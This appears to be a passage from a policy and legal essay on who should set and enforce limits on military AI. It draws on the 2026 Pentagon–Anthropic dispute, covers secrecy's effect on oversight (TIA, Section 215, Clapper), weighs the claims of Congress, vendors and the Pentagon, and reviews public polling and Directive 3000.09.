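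Johns and colleagues suggest a design that would remove the vendor's veto, in which a separate program checks a model's outputs against military doctrine and passes doubtful ones to a human decision maker. The buyer could run this program on a classified network, where the vendor's own classifiers may not work. Claude Gov's risk scores already resemble the checking step. The scores would protect anyone only if an official with the authority to stop an operation read them, and that official would work for the department the limit is supposed to restrain.

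## Secrecy and who can detect a breach

Most of the people who could notice a forbidden use of a classified system work for the agency that is using it. The earlier comparison of legal remedies assumed that Congress and the vendor both heard about the unapproved drone strike within a week, but they might never hear of it. Secrecy can also hide what a limit means. Officials may rely on an unpublished interpretation of a law, so someone who has read the whole law still cannot tell that the officials have broken it. Congress ran into the first problem with Total Information Awareness, a data-mining program, and the second with the bulk collection of Americans' phone records.

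### Congress, the surveillance court and leakers

The public cannot inspect classified work, so others have to do it on the public's behalf. In *Secrecy Surrogates* (2020), the law professor Ashley Deeks calls these people surrogates and argues that the traditional ones provide only limited checks.

Congress set up the House and Senate intelligence committees in the 1970s, when it investigated abuses by the spy agencies. Their members can read classified information, but Deeks finds that they lack strong incentives to challenge the agencies, and sometimes lack the experience. The NDAA requires the Pentagon to write a yearly report on autonomous weapons for the armed services committees. The report covers approvals and exemptions, so the committees would learn of an unapproved strike only if the Pentagon disclosed it or someone else told them.

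The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which Congress created in 1978, meets in secret and rules on surveillance requests. It has no authority over weapons. For most of its history it heard only from government lawyers. Former judges of the court told the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB, 2014), an independent federal watchdog, that they were comfortable hearing one side on individual warrants. But they said opposing views would have helped greatly when the government asked them to approve whole programs.

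The remaining people who could reveal a breach are insiders. A whistleblower takes a complaint to an agency's inspector general and sometimes on to Congress, while a leaker gives classified material to a reporter, which is usually a crime. The law forbids retaliation against whistleblowers, but Deeks notes that they often suffer it anyway. In what she regards as a rare success, a 2019 complaint about President Trump's call with Ukraine's president reached Congress through the official channel and led to impeachment hearings.

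### Total Information Awareness

Total Information Awareness (TIA) was a program at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that aimed to predict terrorist attacks by searching government databases and the personal records of people in the United States. In 2002 DARPA hired John Poindexter, formerly President Reagan's national security adviser, to run it. The Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs* put spending on the projects that could make up the system at $137.5 million for fiscal year 2003. In early 2003 Congress passed an amendment by Senator Ron Wyden that required a detailed report on TIA by May 20 and would otherwise cut off its funding.

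In September 2003 Congress cut off funds for TIA. The *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003), printed in the Congressional Record, barred money in "this or any other Act" for TIA, for "any successor program" in any federal department, and for the individual components that DARPA had developed. The negotiators also ordered Poindexter's former office to close immediately.

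The same section exempted from the ban a program of "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools" for counterterrorism intelligence, which a classified annex described. Agencies could deploy those tools only for military operations abroad, or for foreign intelligence work conducted wholly overseas or wholly against people who were not US citizens. David Sobel, a privacy advocate, told IEEE Spectrum that closing the office drove the government's data mining "underground" instead of ending it (IEEE Spectrum's *TIA Is Dead—Long Live TIA*).

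Two and a half years later, National Journal's *TIA Lives On* (2006) traced two of the most important components to a research body housed at NSA headquarters in Maryland. One was the prototype that tied the program's tools together. In late 2002, the consulting firm Hicks & Associates had won a $19 million contract to build it. After Congress acted, a Hicks executive told subcontractors that "a new sponsor has come forward" and that the project's new name was Basketball. A colleague reminded the staff to refer to TIA as terminated. The other component, Genoa II, which developed tools to help analysts anticipate attacks, became Topsail. A contractor won another $3.7 million for it in October 2005.

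The magazine relied on internal documents, unnamed sources and public records. A Pentagon list of agreements from fiscal year 2004 described Basketball in exactly the words that contract documents had used for the TIA prototype. Anyone could have compared the two, but few people outside the program would have known to look up a project called Basketball.

It is still unclear whether anyone broke the law. Congress had authorized these projects if the classified annex described them; otherwise, the transfers probably violated the ban on successors and components. The ban may also have expired with the fiscal year in September 2004, as riders normally do. If it did, and Congress had not renewed it, the 2005 Topsail contract did not violate it.

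Wyden sat on the Senate Intelligence Committee and had helped lead the effort to close TIA, yet in February 2006 he was still asking whether Poindexter's programs were "going on somewhere else." The directors of national intelligence and the FBI said they did not know. General Michael Hayden, who had recently run the NSA, offered to answer in closed session. Wyden may have known more than he could say in public, but voters learned almost nothing from the exchange.

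Moving the work may also have removed a safeguard, since National Journal reported that the new sponsor might have dropped or scaled back the prototype's privacy-protection technology. The documents did not show that the NSA used the tools to eavesdrop on Americans.

### The secret reading of Section 215

Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the FBI ask the surveillance court for business records that were relevant to one of its investigations. From May 2006 the court used it to order certain phone companies to give the NSA nearly all their call records every day, and it renewed the orders about every 90 days. The records showed which numbers had called each other, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. The NSA had already been collecting such records since late 2001 on the president's authority alone.

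The program depended on an unusual reading of "relevant." The government argued in effect that all of the records were relevant because some would reveal terrorists' contacts and analysts could not know in advance which ones. PCLOB called this reasoning circular and unlimited. It also found that the law allowed only the FBI to obtain records, but these went to the NSA and never to the FBI.

Outsiders could not have argued about the interpretation because they did not know it existed. The statute was public, but the court's orders were secret, and for seven years the court approved the program without writing an opinion on why Section 215 allowed it. Judge Claire Eagan issued the first such opinion on August 29, 2013, almost three months after the program became public.

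Congress voted to extend Section 215 in 2010 and 2011. The intelligence and judiciary committees had received the court's first order and the government's application. Other members could read at most a five-page summary, in a secure room, for a limited time. They could not photocopy it or take their notes away. Before the 2011 vote, the House Intelligence Committee did not make even the summary available to the full House.

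The summary contained no legal analysis and left out facts that a member would have wanted. It did not explain how far one search could spread. Analysts could start from a suspect's number and follow calls outward through three steps. If each phone had 75 contacts not already reached, a single query would cover 75 numbers at the first step, 5,625 at the second and 421,875 at the third. The summary mentioned technical compliance problems but did not convey the court's 2009 finding that the NSA's systems "were never adequately designed to comply" with the court's rules.

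The court learned of those violations because the government reported them. PCLOB found no significant intentional misuse, so this part of the system worked to some extent. But it depended on self-reporting, and neither the agency nor the court recognized the most important breach as a breach.

The program became public on June 5, 2013, when the Guardian published an article based on documents that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had leaked. The government argued that Congress had endorsed its reading of Section 215 by extending the law. PCLOB rejected the argument because most members of Congress had no way to read the interpretation they had supposedly adopted. In May 2015 the Second Circuit held in *ACLU v. Clapper* that the program exceeded what Congress had authorized, without deciding whether it was constitutional.

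The USA FREEDOM Act became law on June 2, 2015, and the bulk program closed that November. According to the House report, the government could no longer engage in "indiscriminate bulk collection" of any type of record. Emptywheel, which quoted the report, doubted that the act fully achieved this, because Congress had left the relevance standard in place.

Congress also tried to prevent another secret interpretation. The act provided for outside lawyers to argue before the surveillance court in novel cases and required the government to review the court's significant opinions for release. Faiza Patel (2025) writes in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI* that the released opinions have shown the public how some programs work and whether agencies have followed the rules, even though the government often blacks out parts of them.

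### Why secrecy blocks lawsuits

Outsiders need standing to sue, and secrecy makes the necessary injury hard to prove. In the Supreme Court's *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the NSA collect foreigners' communications. They worked with people abroad whom the government was likely to monitor. The justices ruled against them 5 to 4, because their injury depended on five uncertain steps:

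1. The government would soon target the foreign contacts.
2. It would do so under section 702 rather than some other power.
3. The surveillance court would approve.
4. The government would succeed in collecting the contacts' messages.
5. Those messages would include some that the plaintiffs had sent or received.

The majority required an injury that was "certainly impending." Even if each of the five steps leading to an injury were 90 percent likely and independent of the others, the chance of all five would be 59 percent. The plaintiffs had also spent money on precautions, such as traveling abroad to talk in person, but the majority held that they could not create an injury by spending money out of fear. The government held all the facts that would have shortened the chain of steps.

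The majority denied that this put section 702 beyond judicial review. It pointed out that, among other routes to review, a communications company could challenge an order to assist. That safeguard had not worked for the phone records program, which was secret at the time. Judge Eagan noted in her opinion that no company ordered to hand over records in bulk had contested the order.

The Guardian's article appeared 99 days after the ruling in *Clapper*. The newspaper had published an order to Verizon, and the American Civil Liberties Union was a Verizon customer, so the group could show that the NSA held its records. That is why its case reached a decision on the merits.

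A plaintiff who can prove an injury may still lose because of the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence if disclosure would endanger national security. If the case cannot go on without that evidence, the judge dismisses it. In 2022 the Supreme Court applied the privilege to evidence about a CIA detention site in Poland, although a European court had found that the site existed. In another case that year, it held that the surveillance act's procedure for reviewing secret evidence does not displace the privilege.

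Two related secrecy rules could keep a vendor from enforcing its limits in court. Under *Totten v. United States* (1875), courts dismiss suits to enforce covert espionage agreements. *State Secrets Sidestep*, an article in the *Cato Supreme Court Review*, explains that courts have generally applied this rule only to secret contracts whose signers knew that no court would enforce them. The Pentagon has announced its 2026 AI agreements, so the *Totten* rule probably does not cover them. The second rule comes from *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), a dispute over a canceled stealth aircraft. The contractors' defense could not go to trial without exposing stealth secrets, so the Supreme Court left both sides where they had stood when the suit began. A vendor that accused the Pentagon of using its model for strikes its contract forbids could likewise spend years in court and end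 up where it started.

### What a vendor can see and say

Statutes are public, but vendors' contracts usually are not. Tillipman argues that outsiders cannot assess how a contract's limits work in practice without its full text. This secrecy also reduces the number of people who could report a breach. Suppose an analyst sees colleagues use OpenAI's model to track one American through purchased location data. That may breach the March 2026 contract terms, but it may not break any law, and the analyst has probably never seen the contract.

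The vendor knows its own terms but, as with Claude Gov, may see nothing about how the customer uses its product. An integrator's staff may see more, but the integrator may have no interest in enforcing the developer's limit.

OpenAI's security-cleared staff should be better able to detect a breach, since the company hosts its models. But they work under nondisclosure agreements, and the government can prosecute people who reveal classified information.

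Cleared employees who detect a breach may find it difficult to tell even their own employer. Deeks describes companies' complaints that cleared employees who learn of a cyber threat struggle to give uncleared colleagues information they can act on. Similarly, an engineer with a clearance may recognize a request that violates the vendor's limits on military use but not be allowed to tell the lawyer or executive who could suspend the service. A vendor could reduce the problem by obtaining clearances in advance for the people who would make that decision, but the government grants clearances and can withdraw them.

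| Who might detect a breach | Statutory limit on weapons | Statutory limit on surveillance | Vendor's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional committees | Reports and waiver notices that the Pentagon writes | Court orders and briefings, with much less for other members | The contract, if they demand it |
| Surveillance court | Nothing | The government's requests, and violations that it reports | Nothing |
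| Vendor's cleared staff | Use of their product, if they host it | The same, plus orders addressed to the company | The contract and, if they host the model, part of its use |
| People affected | The strike, but rarely how anyone chose the target | Usually nothing | Usually nothing |
| Journalists | Leaks, witnesses and public records | Leaks and public records | Leaks, public records and former employees |

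Journalists are the only outsiders who can learn something about every kind of limit. They exposed the phone records program, the fate of TIA and, in Israel, Unit 8200's use of Microsoft's cloud. But they depend on people who take risks to talk to them, so nobody knows how many breaches no source has disclosed.

### Companies as a check on secret programs

In *Secrecy Surrogates*, Deeks argues that technology companies, state and local governments, and foreign allies can supplement the traditional checks. In her account, the government needs technology companies' expertise and infrastructure to counter hackers, election interference and terrorism, so it has to share some secrets with them or ask for their help. The companies want accurate intelligence to protect their customers. They also don't want to be known for helping the government break the law, especially since a leak could later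 reveal their cooperation.

A company can therefore object without revealing secrets. It can refuse a request, demand evidence, go to court or complain publicly in general terms, which may prompt Congress to investigate. Before the September 11 attacks, the phone company Qwest resisted an NSA request for access to its network because the agency had no court order. After the attacks, it refused to hand over phone records without a warrant. In 2019 the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee said he first learned of Russian attacks on three Senate campaigns when a Microsoft representative mentioned them at a conference. Deeks adds that officials who expect scrutiny from a company will often correct a plan before anyone objects.

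She answers several objections to her view. Checks of this kind are unpredictable, and the executive decides which secrets to share. Companies may also be lenient with a customer whose contracts they want to keep, and some have helped with surveillance that harmed civil liberties. She replies that every check on secret activity is partial, that companies increasingly want to be seen as their customers' advocates, and that reforming the executive's internal procedures has proved extremely difficult.

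Most of her examples apply better to phone and software companies than to vendors of military AI. Microsoft could tell the public about Russian hacking because it had found the attacks itself, but an AI vendor will get much of its information about a classified operation from the customer. The phone companies' silence about Section 215 is also evidence against her argument, since they had received the orders and could have contested them.

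Deeks acknowledges that companies can check the government only while it requires their cooperation. The 2026 dispute tested this claim. In February the Pentagon depended on Anthropic for its classified AI, which should have made the company a strong surrogate. Instead, officials treated an executive's question about an operation as a reason for distrust, and by October the department no longer needed the company. As her theory predicts, Anthropic's protest did show the public, without revealing classified facts, that the Pentagon was demanding contracts without a vendor's limits on surveillance or autonomous weapons. But it did not reveal how the military was using the model.

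Patel doubts that AI companies will act as a check at all. She points out that they lobby for the use of AI in national security and warn that regulation would harm innovation. Anthropic's refusal suggests that this isn't true of every company, but the agreements that eight others signed support her view.

### The double black box

In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, Deeks later argues that using AI in national security work combines two "black boxes." The work is already opaque to outsiders because it is secret, and many AI systems are opaque even to their users, who cannot see why a system reached a recommendation. As a result, she argues, officials cannot fully understand how they reach decisions, and those who oversee them understand even less.

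Her book of the same name, excerpted in the Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, describes how the problem develops. Government lawyers normally question the official who proposes an operation. They cannot question a model about which factors it weighed, and they may be unable to trace a contractor's training data, some of which the government might have had no right to collect. Engineers make choices that lawyers and policymakers used to make. When something goes wrong, investigators must decide whether the developer, the integrator, the officer who used the system or the official who approved it is responsible. The Freedom of Information Act does not apply to contractors, so the public cannot use it to request their records.

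Deeks's worry about lawyers has a precedent that didn't involve AI. Intelligence officials once misunderstood how the NSA's tools worked and described them incorrectly to the surveillance court. She expects such mistakes to become common with neural networks.

The argument is stronger for some limits than for others. An investigator may find no clear answer to why a model recommended a particular house, but needs only a reliable record of who approved what and when to learn whether an operator approved the strike. Such a record would also show whether someone had breached the limit in the invented statute, or a ban on searching Americans' records without a court order. For these limits, ordinary secrecy is the main obstacle. AI could even make breaches easier to detect, because software can log every request, while officials rarely write down every conversation. An investigator would still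 need access to the logs, and a two-second approval would look the same as a careful one unless the log recorded how long it took.

Deeks's proposed remedies include new reporting duties, a joint congressional committee on AI, and a statute, modeled on the law for covert action, to govern high-risk national security AI. Patel objects that the reporting rules for covert action and war assume separate events that an official can describe to Congress. An AI system that supports commanders may run all day and produce thousands of recommendations, so Congress would first have to decide which ones count as events. Legislators and their staff might also lack the expertise to judge what they received.

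A presidential memorandum of October 2024 required agencies to keep yearly inventories of national security AI with a high impact on rights and safety, but did not provide for releasing them. Patel suggests that Congress require declassified versions and order the release of important surveillance court opinions on AI. Publishing an opinion would reveal a strained interpretation of a statute, as it would have for Section 215. It would not have revealed that Basketball was the TIA prototype, because a change of name hid that project.

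## Who has the right to set the limits

Publishing every contract and secret court opinion would show which limits exist but would not settle who should set them. A statute has a stronger claim to legitimacy than a contract clause because elected members of Congress have to vote for it. But Congress has mostly not voted on limits for military AI. In the meantime, the Pentagon and the companies have been setting them, and each can make a case for its right to do so.

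### The case for Congress

A week before the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) argued from three premises in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* that neither side should set the limits.

1. Decisions about the power of the state need democratic authority.
2. A defense secretary and a chief executive who bargain in private do not supply it.
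3. Only a law can outlast both of them.

The best objection to the premise about democratic authority is that private refusals limit the state all the time. Pfizer announced in 2016 that it would stop its drugs from being sold for executions, although legislatures had voted for the death penalty, and it needed no mandate to do so. Democratic authority matters more for using the state's power than for refusing to help. Rozenshtein accepts part of this, writing that Anthropic has no obligation to sell to the military without conditions, but he objects to companies "unilaterally constraining the government through product design."

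Limits set by contract have some democratic backing. Voters elected the president, the Senate confirmed Hegseth, and Congress gave the department the power to sign such agreements and the money to pay for them. Officials who accept a vendor's limit are therefore using authority that came from Congress. But Congress granted that authority for buying things, and it did not vote on whether software may search Americans' purchased location records. Public criticism led OpenAI and the department to rewrite their clause on that subject within days, but the critics had no vote on the new wording.

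On durability, Rozenshtein predicted that if Anthropic held firm, the government would get unrestricted AI from someone else, and by October it had. The strongest evidence against him is the Pentagon's own policy. Directive 3000.09 has governed autonomous weapons since 2012, through three changes of president, while Congress has added reporting requirements but no limits. Congress's moratorium on using landmines, by contrast, never took effect. Evidently a rule the executive writes alone can outlast a law. But each of those presidents found the directive acceptable, and in June 2026 a single White House order was enough to reopen it. To change a statute, the president would have needed a majority in both chambers.

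Congress's long inaction is a harder problem for Rozenshtein, because saying that Congress should decide does not settle who sets the limits until it does. The bills now before Congress may shorten that period. Inaction does not transfer Congress's authority to a vendor, but Anthropic's two exceptions did not override any decision by Congress, which had neither ordered nor banned the uses they forbade.

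Rozenshtein wants Congress to regulate both the military and its vendors. It could specify which AI systems the military may buy and under what conditions, and what companies must build into those systems or leave out. Castro (2026), writing from a think tank partly funded by technology companies, reaches the same conclusion in *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*. He argues that people will treat AI safeguards as negotiable if contract pressure can remove them, whereas safeguards in law can become stable expectations.

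### The seller's case

The simplest argument for the vendors, which Castro also makes, is that in a market economy the military decides what to buy, and companies decide what to sell and on what conditions. Several robot makers, for example, have pledged not to weaponize their general-purpose robots. A company that declines does not give orders to soldiers, and the government remains free to do the same thing with another product. Two federal courts have disagreed over whether the government punished Anthropic for its speech, but neither held that the company had to sell.

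The maker may also know best where its product fails. In remarks broadcast by WBUR (2026), Amodei said that today's AI systems are "nowhere near reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons and that nobody has solved their basic unpredictability. Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues, in *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails*, suggest reading Anthropic's position partly as a product warning, since language models make errors and conditions in war are varied and volatile.

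A company's knowledge of its product gives it a strong claim to be heard but a weaker claim to decide. The Pentagon can run its own tests, and its officers know more than Anthropic does about the conditions a weapon must handle. A warning about reliability also stops applying once the product improves, as Amodei seemed to accept when he said such weapons may become critical to defense.

The argument from expertise does not support vendors' limits on surveillance. Amodei is worried because Claude may be good at piecing together a person's movements from purchased records. His objection concerns privacy and the limits of current law, and an AI company's engineers know no more about these than other citizens do. Dorsey and colleagues add that Anthropic's limits are minimal, since they protect only Americans from mass surveillance and may permit targeting tools that leave a human nominally in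 charge. A statute might well have the same gaps, because foreigners cannot vote for Congress.

A vendor answers to its customers. Newsday (2026) reported that Claude overtook ChatGPT in American phone downloads in the week after the break, and described this as a sign of support for Anthropic. But customers choose a chatbot for many reasons, and people who buy nothing have no say.

### The Pentagon's case

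The Pentagon holds that the president and the officials under him decide which lawful missions the military carries out. Minevich (2026) makes the same point in a Fortune commentary, *Anthropic just sued the Pentagon*, writing that "No one elected Dario Amodei." Minevich expected Anthropic to win in court but still thought its demand unacceptable. Voters can remove a president who misuses the military, but not a company's chief executive. Soldiers also need one chain of command, and a supplier that can forbid a mission stands outside it.

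This case depends on what "lawful" means and who decides. Dorsey and colleagues say the most fundamental question in the dispute is who has the power to interpret the law. They note that few rules deal specifically with military AI and that the United States has opposed writing more, so a promise to obey existing law places few limits on the department. Rozenshtein makes a similar point about surveillance, where Congress wrote the statutes long before software could monitor millions of people at once. An election gives officials authority to act under the law, but that authority is weaker where the law does not address an issue or where the officials wrote the rules themselves.

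The Pentagon's argument also doesn't justify everything Hegseth demanded. If elected officials decide on missions, a company may not order the military to cancel one, but it doesn't follow that the company must supply the tools. Rozenshtein concludes that neither side may "conscript the other," so Anthropic may keep its limits and the Pentagon may find another vendor.

### Refusing a sale and vetoing a use

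Much of the dispute comes from treating a right to refuse and a veto as the same thing. A company that refuses decides whether to sell, or to keep selling, and bears most of the cost itself, while a veto lets it decide whether a particular use goes ahead after the buyer has come to rely on the product. The seller's case supports refusal well but gives little support to a veto, because by then the buyer can't switch to another supplier in time.

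Whether the buyer has an alternative can matter more than the legal form. When Musk declined to provide Starlink coverage near Crimea, he was formally refusing a request, but Ukraine had no other network to guide its drones that night, so the refusal stopped the operation. By contrast, Anthropic's exceptions on classified networks were only contract terms, which the company could not enforce technically. But in February the department had no other model on those networks, so it could not easily walk away.

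A contractual limit that the government agrees to is also partly its own. Governments routinely bind themselves by contract, and a department that agrees in July not to use a product for surveillance has no democratic grounds to complain in February that the vendor imposed the term. The public has a stronger complaint because it had no part in the agreement and could not read it. A future secretary might also object, but can let a two-year agreement lapse.

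### The plane maker

Rozenshtein tests the vendor's claim to set limits by comparing it to the sale of a fighter jet. Most people would probably agree that Lockheed Martin should not sell the military an F-35 and then tell the Pentagon which missions it can fly. Most supporters of Anthropic should likewise oppose the company setting limits simply because it disliked a particular war.

The example becomes less clear when the maker's reason changes. If Lockheed forbids flights above a certain speed because the wings may crack, pilots obey without thinking that the company commands the Air Force. If Lockheed also forbade the plane to fire without a pilot's approval because the targeting software mistakes buses for missile launchers, it would still be making a claim about what the machine can safely do, but it would also be ruling out a way of fighting. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons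 is closest to this second case. Its surveillance limit resembles a ban on flying over American cities to photograph residents, a matter on which the maker has no special knowledge.

Sellers sometimes attach conditions to the use of weapons. Ukraine promised Washington not to fire American cluster shells into populated urban areas, and few people thought this put the United States in command of Ukraine's army. But a government set those conditions, under laws passed by a legislature. Rozenshtein's example therefore shows that a private company is a poor choice to decide which missions are right, but not that a buyer must be free of every condition or that Lockheed would have to sell the plane.

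### The next administration

In the other example, Rozenshtein imagines a more conventional administration in 2029, of either party, that relies on xAI. The company refuses to support asylum processing or enforcing civil rights law. Rozenshtein says the president should of course be able to stop using xAI.

Suppose voters had elected that president partly to reopen the asylum system. If xAI has only a right to refuse, the administration changes suppliers and loses time. The Pentagon needed just over seven months to remove Claude, about a seventh of a presidential term. If xAI has a veto and the administration cannot switch, xAI has blocked a policy that helped win the election. Anyone who wanted Anthropic to have the power to stop a use mid-contract would have to give xAI the same power.

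The two cases differ because asylum and civil rights laws give people rights, so a vendor that obstructs those laws obstructs Congress as well as the president. No statute ordered the military to build autonomous weapons with Claude or to analyze Americans' records in bulk. Refusing to help with a lawful duty also harms people waiting for a decision, while refusing to help with surveillance mostly leaves people alone. These are good reasons to judge the two companies differently, but the argument that elected officials must have unrestricted tools does not depend on these differences.

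The example also poses a problem for the Pentagon's supporters. If a defense secretary can exclude Anthropic as a supply chain risk because it restricts lawful uses, a secretary in 2029 can do the same to xAI. A rule that both parties could accept, whichever one held power, would probably let the company refuse a use, let the government end the contract, and limit the penalty to the lost business.

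### Congress's power over the means of war

Rozenshtein's argument assumes that Congress may tell the military how to fight. Article I of the Constitution lets it raise armies, provide a navy and make rules "for the Government and Regulation of the land and naval Forces." Article II makes the president commander in chief. Lawyers disagree about what happens when a statute and the commander in chief conflict.

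Discussions of who may set these limits usually start with a 1952 Supreme Court case. During the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's privately owned steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Court ruled against him. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a concurring opinion that a president's power is at its "lowest ebb" when he acts against the will of Congress. He did not say exactly how much power the president still has.

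In *The Commander in Chief at the Lowest Ebb*, a history of the conflict between Congress and the president over war powers since 1789, Barron and Lederman (2008) argue that Congress has always regulated the conduct of war, sometimes in the middle of one, and that presidents mostly obeyed. In 1799, Congress let the Navy seize American ships sailing to French ports, and President Adams's administration told captains to seize ships coming from them as well. The Supreme Court later held a captain liable for following that order. Before the United States entered the Second World War, Franklin Roosevelt obeyed limits on sending troops to Iceland and torpedo boats to Britain. Barron and Lederman find that the executive branch did not unequivocally claim a broad power to override such laws until 1950. As of 2008, they write, the Supreme Court had never struck down a statute for restricting the president's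 decisions about how to wage war.

They do recognize that Congress may not take command away from the president. It could not, for example, put a general in charge of a war and forbid the president to direct or remove that general. They also accept that a president might have some basis for ignoring a restriction when the nation's survival required it.

Saikrishna Prakash (2023), in *Deciphering the Commander-in-Chief Clause*, reaches a similar conclusion from the meaning of the title "commander in chief." In the eighteenth century, Britain had hundreds of commanders in chief, one for each unit, and nearly all of them took orders. George Washington held the title while the Continental Congress directed him. Prakash compares the president to an editor in chief, who is the principal editor but can still be given instructions. On this reading, a president's real influence over military law comes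 from other powers, including the veto.

Recent administrations of both parties have claimed that Congress cannot limit some of the president's military powers. Prakash lists such claims by President Clinton's lawyers about placing American troops under United Nations commanders, by George W. Bush's about the treatment of prisoners, and by Obama's about transfers from Guantanamo, a claim that Trump and Biden repeated. *The President as Commander in Chief*, an article in the *Ave Maria Law Review*, defends claims of this kind, arguing from the origins of Article II and from presidential practice that the president may act alone "even in many cases when his actions defy congressional will." The courts have given this view some support. Chief Justice Salmon Chase wrote in 1866 that Congress may not interfere with "the command of the forces and the conduct of campaigns," and the Supreme Court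 repeated the idea in 2006, though neither passage decided a case.

The hypothetical statute requiring an operator to approve each human target would probably survive on Barron and Lederman's account, because it does not choose a battle or a target and the operator remains under the president's command. A law that sent each target to an independent board would be less likely to survive. On the opposing view, the president's lawyers could argue that the statute does direct a campaign, since requiring approval for each crewed target might decide the battle if hundreds of armed boats and drones attacked a fleet at once. The statute's waiver partly answers this objection, provided the Secretary signs it in time.

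Barron and Lederman expect judges to hear cases about detained people far more often than cases about battlefield rules, so courts might never decide whether Congress can limit how the president conducts a war. The executive's own lawyers would then decide. A broad reading of presidential power would weaken every statutory limit on military AI but leave a vendor's right to refuse largely intact. Truman's defeat in the steel seizure case suggests that a president cannot take over a company on his authority as commander in chief alone, even in wartime. He would need a statute such as the Defense Production Act, and Congress could write an exception into it.

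### What Americans told pollsters

At least five polls in February and March 2026 asked Americans, in some form, who should decide. Morning Consult conducted two of them, one for the technology think tank where Castro works (ITIF, *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits*, 2026) and one for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies for AI regulation (ARI, *National Tracking Poll*, 2026). The others came from Data for Progress (2026), The Economist/YouGov (2026) and Change Research (*Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use*, 2026).

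| Poll | Sample and dates | What it asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF | 1,976 adults, February 25 | May companies restrict uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, or must they give the military full access? | 53% may restrict; 29% full access |
| Data for Progress | 1,251 likely voters, March 6–8 | Should the government "be able to compel AI companies to provide unrestricted access" for military operations? | 39% agree; 53% disagree |
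| Data for Progress | The same | The same, for "analyzing citizens' personal data" | 29% agree; 66% disagree |
| ARI | 2,200 adults, March 6–8 | What should the government do if a company refuses mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons? | 41% negotiate limits; 16% ban the company from US business; 12% require the uses; 31% not sure |
| The Economist/YouGov | 1,563 adult citizens, March 6–9 | Should the military be able to use AI tools "any way it wants," or should companies be able to restrict it? | 25% military; 44% companies; 32% not sure |
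| Change Research | 1,541 registered voters, March 8–12 | Who should prevail if a company does not want the military to use its software for certain purposes? | 42% the company; 23% a compromise; 17% the military |

No poll question found majority support for forcing companies to comply, so the Pentagon cannot claim that the public backed its demand. Majorities opposed compulsion in both Data for Progress questions, and a majority in ITIF's poll said companies may restrict their products. In the other three polls, no answer reached half. The wording probably accounts for some of the differences. The Economist/YouGov question referred to a military right to use AI "any way it wants," while the Pentagon had asked for any lawful use. Data for Progress mentioned competition with China and Russia before asking about military operations.

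Opinion differed widely by party. Democrats favored the companies over the military by 64 percent to 10, while Republicans favored the military by 47 to 24, according to YouGov (2026). Data for Progress found that Republicans supported compelling access for military operations, 55 to 36, but opposed it for citizens' personal data, 52 to 40. Some of this partisan split may reflect who is president more than views on who should decide. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI. An administration like the one Rozenshtein imagines for 2029 might reverse the parties' positions again.

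In ITIF's poll, 56 percent of respondents had heard little or nothing about the dispute. Opinions on the weapons themselves depend on how the question is framed. In a 2025 Gallup survey of 3,128 adults, 48 percent opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39 percent supported it, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). Support rose to 53 percent when respondents were asked to suppose that another country was building them.

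Answers vary less on whether a human should make the decision to kill. Fox News found in March that 93 percent of 1,001 registered voters wanted a human to make the final decision on a potentially lethal strike. For *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation had 1,202 adults read arguments for and against a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. Majorities found the arguments against it convincing, but 74 percent still favored the treaty. People are more divided on surveillance, at least when the question leaves out Americans' own data. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March survey of 1,397 adults, 45 percent supported and 44 percent opposed the military's use of AI in surveillance for security purposes.

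Congress could learn from these results that a rule on human approval would be popular. The results cannot establish who has the authority to write it, because a lawful rule binds the military even when most people dislike it, and constitutional rights against surveillance do not depend on majority support. None of the five polls in the table offered Congress as an answer to its question about who should prevail, though Change Research reports that respondents who chose "something else" often asked for Congress to step in.

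Congress has the best constitutional claim to set the limits, but few Americans have much confidence in it. In June, Gallup (2026) found that 61 percent of Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the military, 27 percent in the presidency, 20 percent in large technology companies and 9 percent in Congress. In September, only 24 percent told Quinnipiac University that they had a lot of trust or some trust in the leaders of AI companies. Low confidence in Congress may help to explain why so many Americans were content to let a company refuse.

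## Which kind of limit suits autonomous weapons

Members of Congress have drafted rules for autonomous weapons despite low confidence in Congress. Between March and June 2026, Democratic senators introduced five bills that would limit military AI. The Republican-led Senate Armed Services Committee then put much of their language into its draft of the NDAA for fiscal year 2027. None of that language is law yet, so the current limits come from older sources.

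### What binds the Pentagon now

Directive 3000.09 sets most of the US limits on autonomous weapons. The 2023 version requires a weapon to finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator before continuing. Testers must try it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Its controls must show a trained operator what it is doing and how to switch it off. The directive's best-known phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment," means that people must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service. No one has to steer it, so a commander can meet the standard hours before the weapon picks a target.

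The update that the president ordered for September 2026 could change any of these terms. If it does, earlier NDAAs require the Pentagon to tell the defense committees, but not the public. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the NDAA for 2026 also requires the Pentagon to set up a committee of senior officials to make policy on advanced AI and to write a standard method for assessing the AI models it uses. These laws require officials to explain their choices but do not ban any weapon.

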